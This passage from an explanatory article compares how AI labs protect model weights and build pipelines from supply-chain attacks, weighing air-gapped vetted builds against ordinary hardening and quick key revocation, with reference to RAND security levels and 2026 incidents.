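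OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 included vetting and monitoring third-party suppliers and software libraries. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework matched dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels, so a reader can look up roughly what each level involves. xAI and Meta published broader statements, which don't explain how either company handles a new version of a Python package. xAI wrote that its security was good enough to keep motivated non-state attackers from stealing critical information about its models. Meta promised to protect its riskiest models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

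These are the companies' own descriptions, and companies revise such documents often. A control may also be in place on only some machines, as OpenAI's release-age delay was when the TanStack malware arrived. Taking part in work on standards doesn't prove that a company has adopted them. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security for their help, but add that the people listed don't necessarily endorse the whole draft.

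Outside reviews would be better evidence. The NCC Group's audit of Google's Private AI Compute shows that a large company will sometimes pay for such a review and publish it, although that audit concerned users' requests, not the screening of packages. RAND calls for an external penetration test at SL2 and above. At SL3, the testers also get the lab's code and an employee's login, which gives them roughly the access that malware on a developer's laptop would have.

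Labs could also publish the results of a test that RAND recommends for SL4. The security team places harmless software inside the protected system, where it repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact the internet. Outsiders would learn much more from a count of its successes than from a list of controls, and the count wouldn't reveal how the defences work. One expert told RAND that classified government networks had about 300 unintended connections a year, so if a lab reported no successes, outsiders might have reason to question its test.

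Large customers can ask for this kind of evidence before signing a contract. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the NSA and its partners want their advice to shape what buyers ask AI vendors. The advice covers software and third-party services as well as models, training data, hardware and infrastructure.

### The case for vetted, offline builds

A more expensive option is for a lab to build its most sensitive software on machines with no internet connection. Every package comes from a private mirror, and the lab reviews each one before adding it. A newly compromised package can't reach the build without passing review, and any malware that does pass can't contact its author from these machines.

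The main argument for paying so much is that a lab can replace a stolen key within hours but can't recall stolen weights, and the thief can run the model without any of the lab's safeguards. The public record may also understate the threat. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. Labs also can't add this protection quickly, because chip makers have to design the security features into the hardware before manufacturing it.

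Reviewing every library would slow the work down, because researchers constantly try new ones and each would have to wait for a reviewer. Security fixes would wait in the same queue unless the lab gave them priority. Reviewers would catch crude malware, but they might well miss an attack prepared as patiently as the xz back door. Closed networks aren't perfect either. RAND cites 17 families of malware that attackers used against them over 15 years, all involving USB devices.

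A disconnected network also can't run a public chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues limit their design to development, training and use inside the lab. For public services, RAND proposed special hardware that would store the weights and never output them, but it knew of no existing version. User conversations would remain on ordinary connected servers. These objections are strong against isolating a whole company, but much weaker against isolating only the machines that train the most capable models and store the master copies, where a slow update does less harm and a theft would do the most.

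### The case for ordinary hardening and quick recovery

The cheaper approach relies on narrow permissions, good monitoring, short update delays and keys that a lab can replace quickly. *Closing the Chain* (2025) offers some of the best support for it. The study examined 106 reports on the attack on the software company SolarWinds, the Log4j vulnerability and the xz back door. It matched the attackers' techniques with 73 tasks from ten security frameworks and ranked the tasks. The top three, all of which a lab can do without closing its network, were role-based access control (permissions that depend on a person's job), system monitoring and boundary protection.

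The 2026 incidents support the same conclusion. A one-day delay would have kept out the malicious Axios release, and revoking a single key would have closed the attacker's route into LiteLLM in October. RAND's experts disagreed about much else but overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-run security foundations are important. These measures also protect user data and build pipelines, which benefit little from isolating the weights.

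There are two good replies to this argument. *Closing the Chain* ranked tasks by matching them with known techniques, so its scores don't measure how often a task stops an attack. The 2026 incidents are also weak evidence about a state that wants one particular model and is willing to wait, and quick recovery doesn't help once that state has the weights.

The second reply is that people often forget ordinary measures, even cheap ones. LiteLLM, for example, meant to revoke a key but forgot. The expensive equipment has an advantage here, because a physical limit on outgoing data keeps working when somebody forgets a task.

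Most labs should start with ordinary hardening, because an attacker who can use a forgotten key doesn't need to defeat more elaborate defenses. RAND similarly recommends that a lab make one security level work well before paying for the next. It makes an exception for labs that must move up several levels within a few years, which should start early on whatever takes longest. For example, a lab that expects to need better-protected chips by 2029 has to talk to chip makers now, even if it is still securing its laptops.
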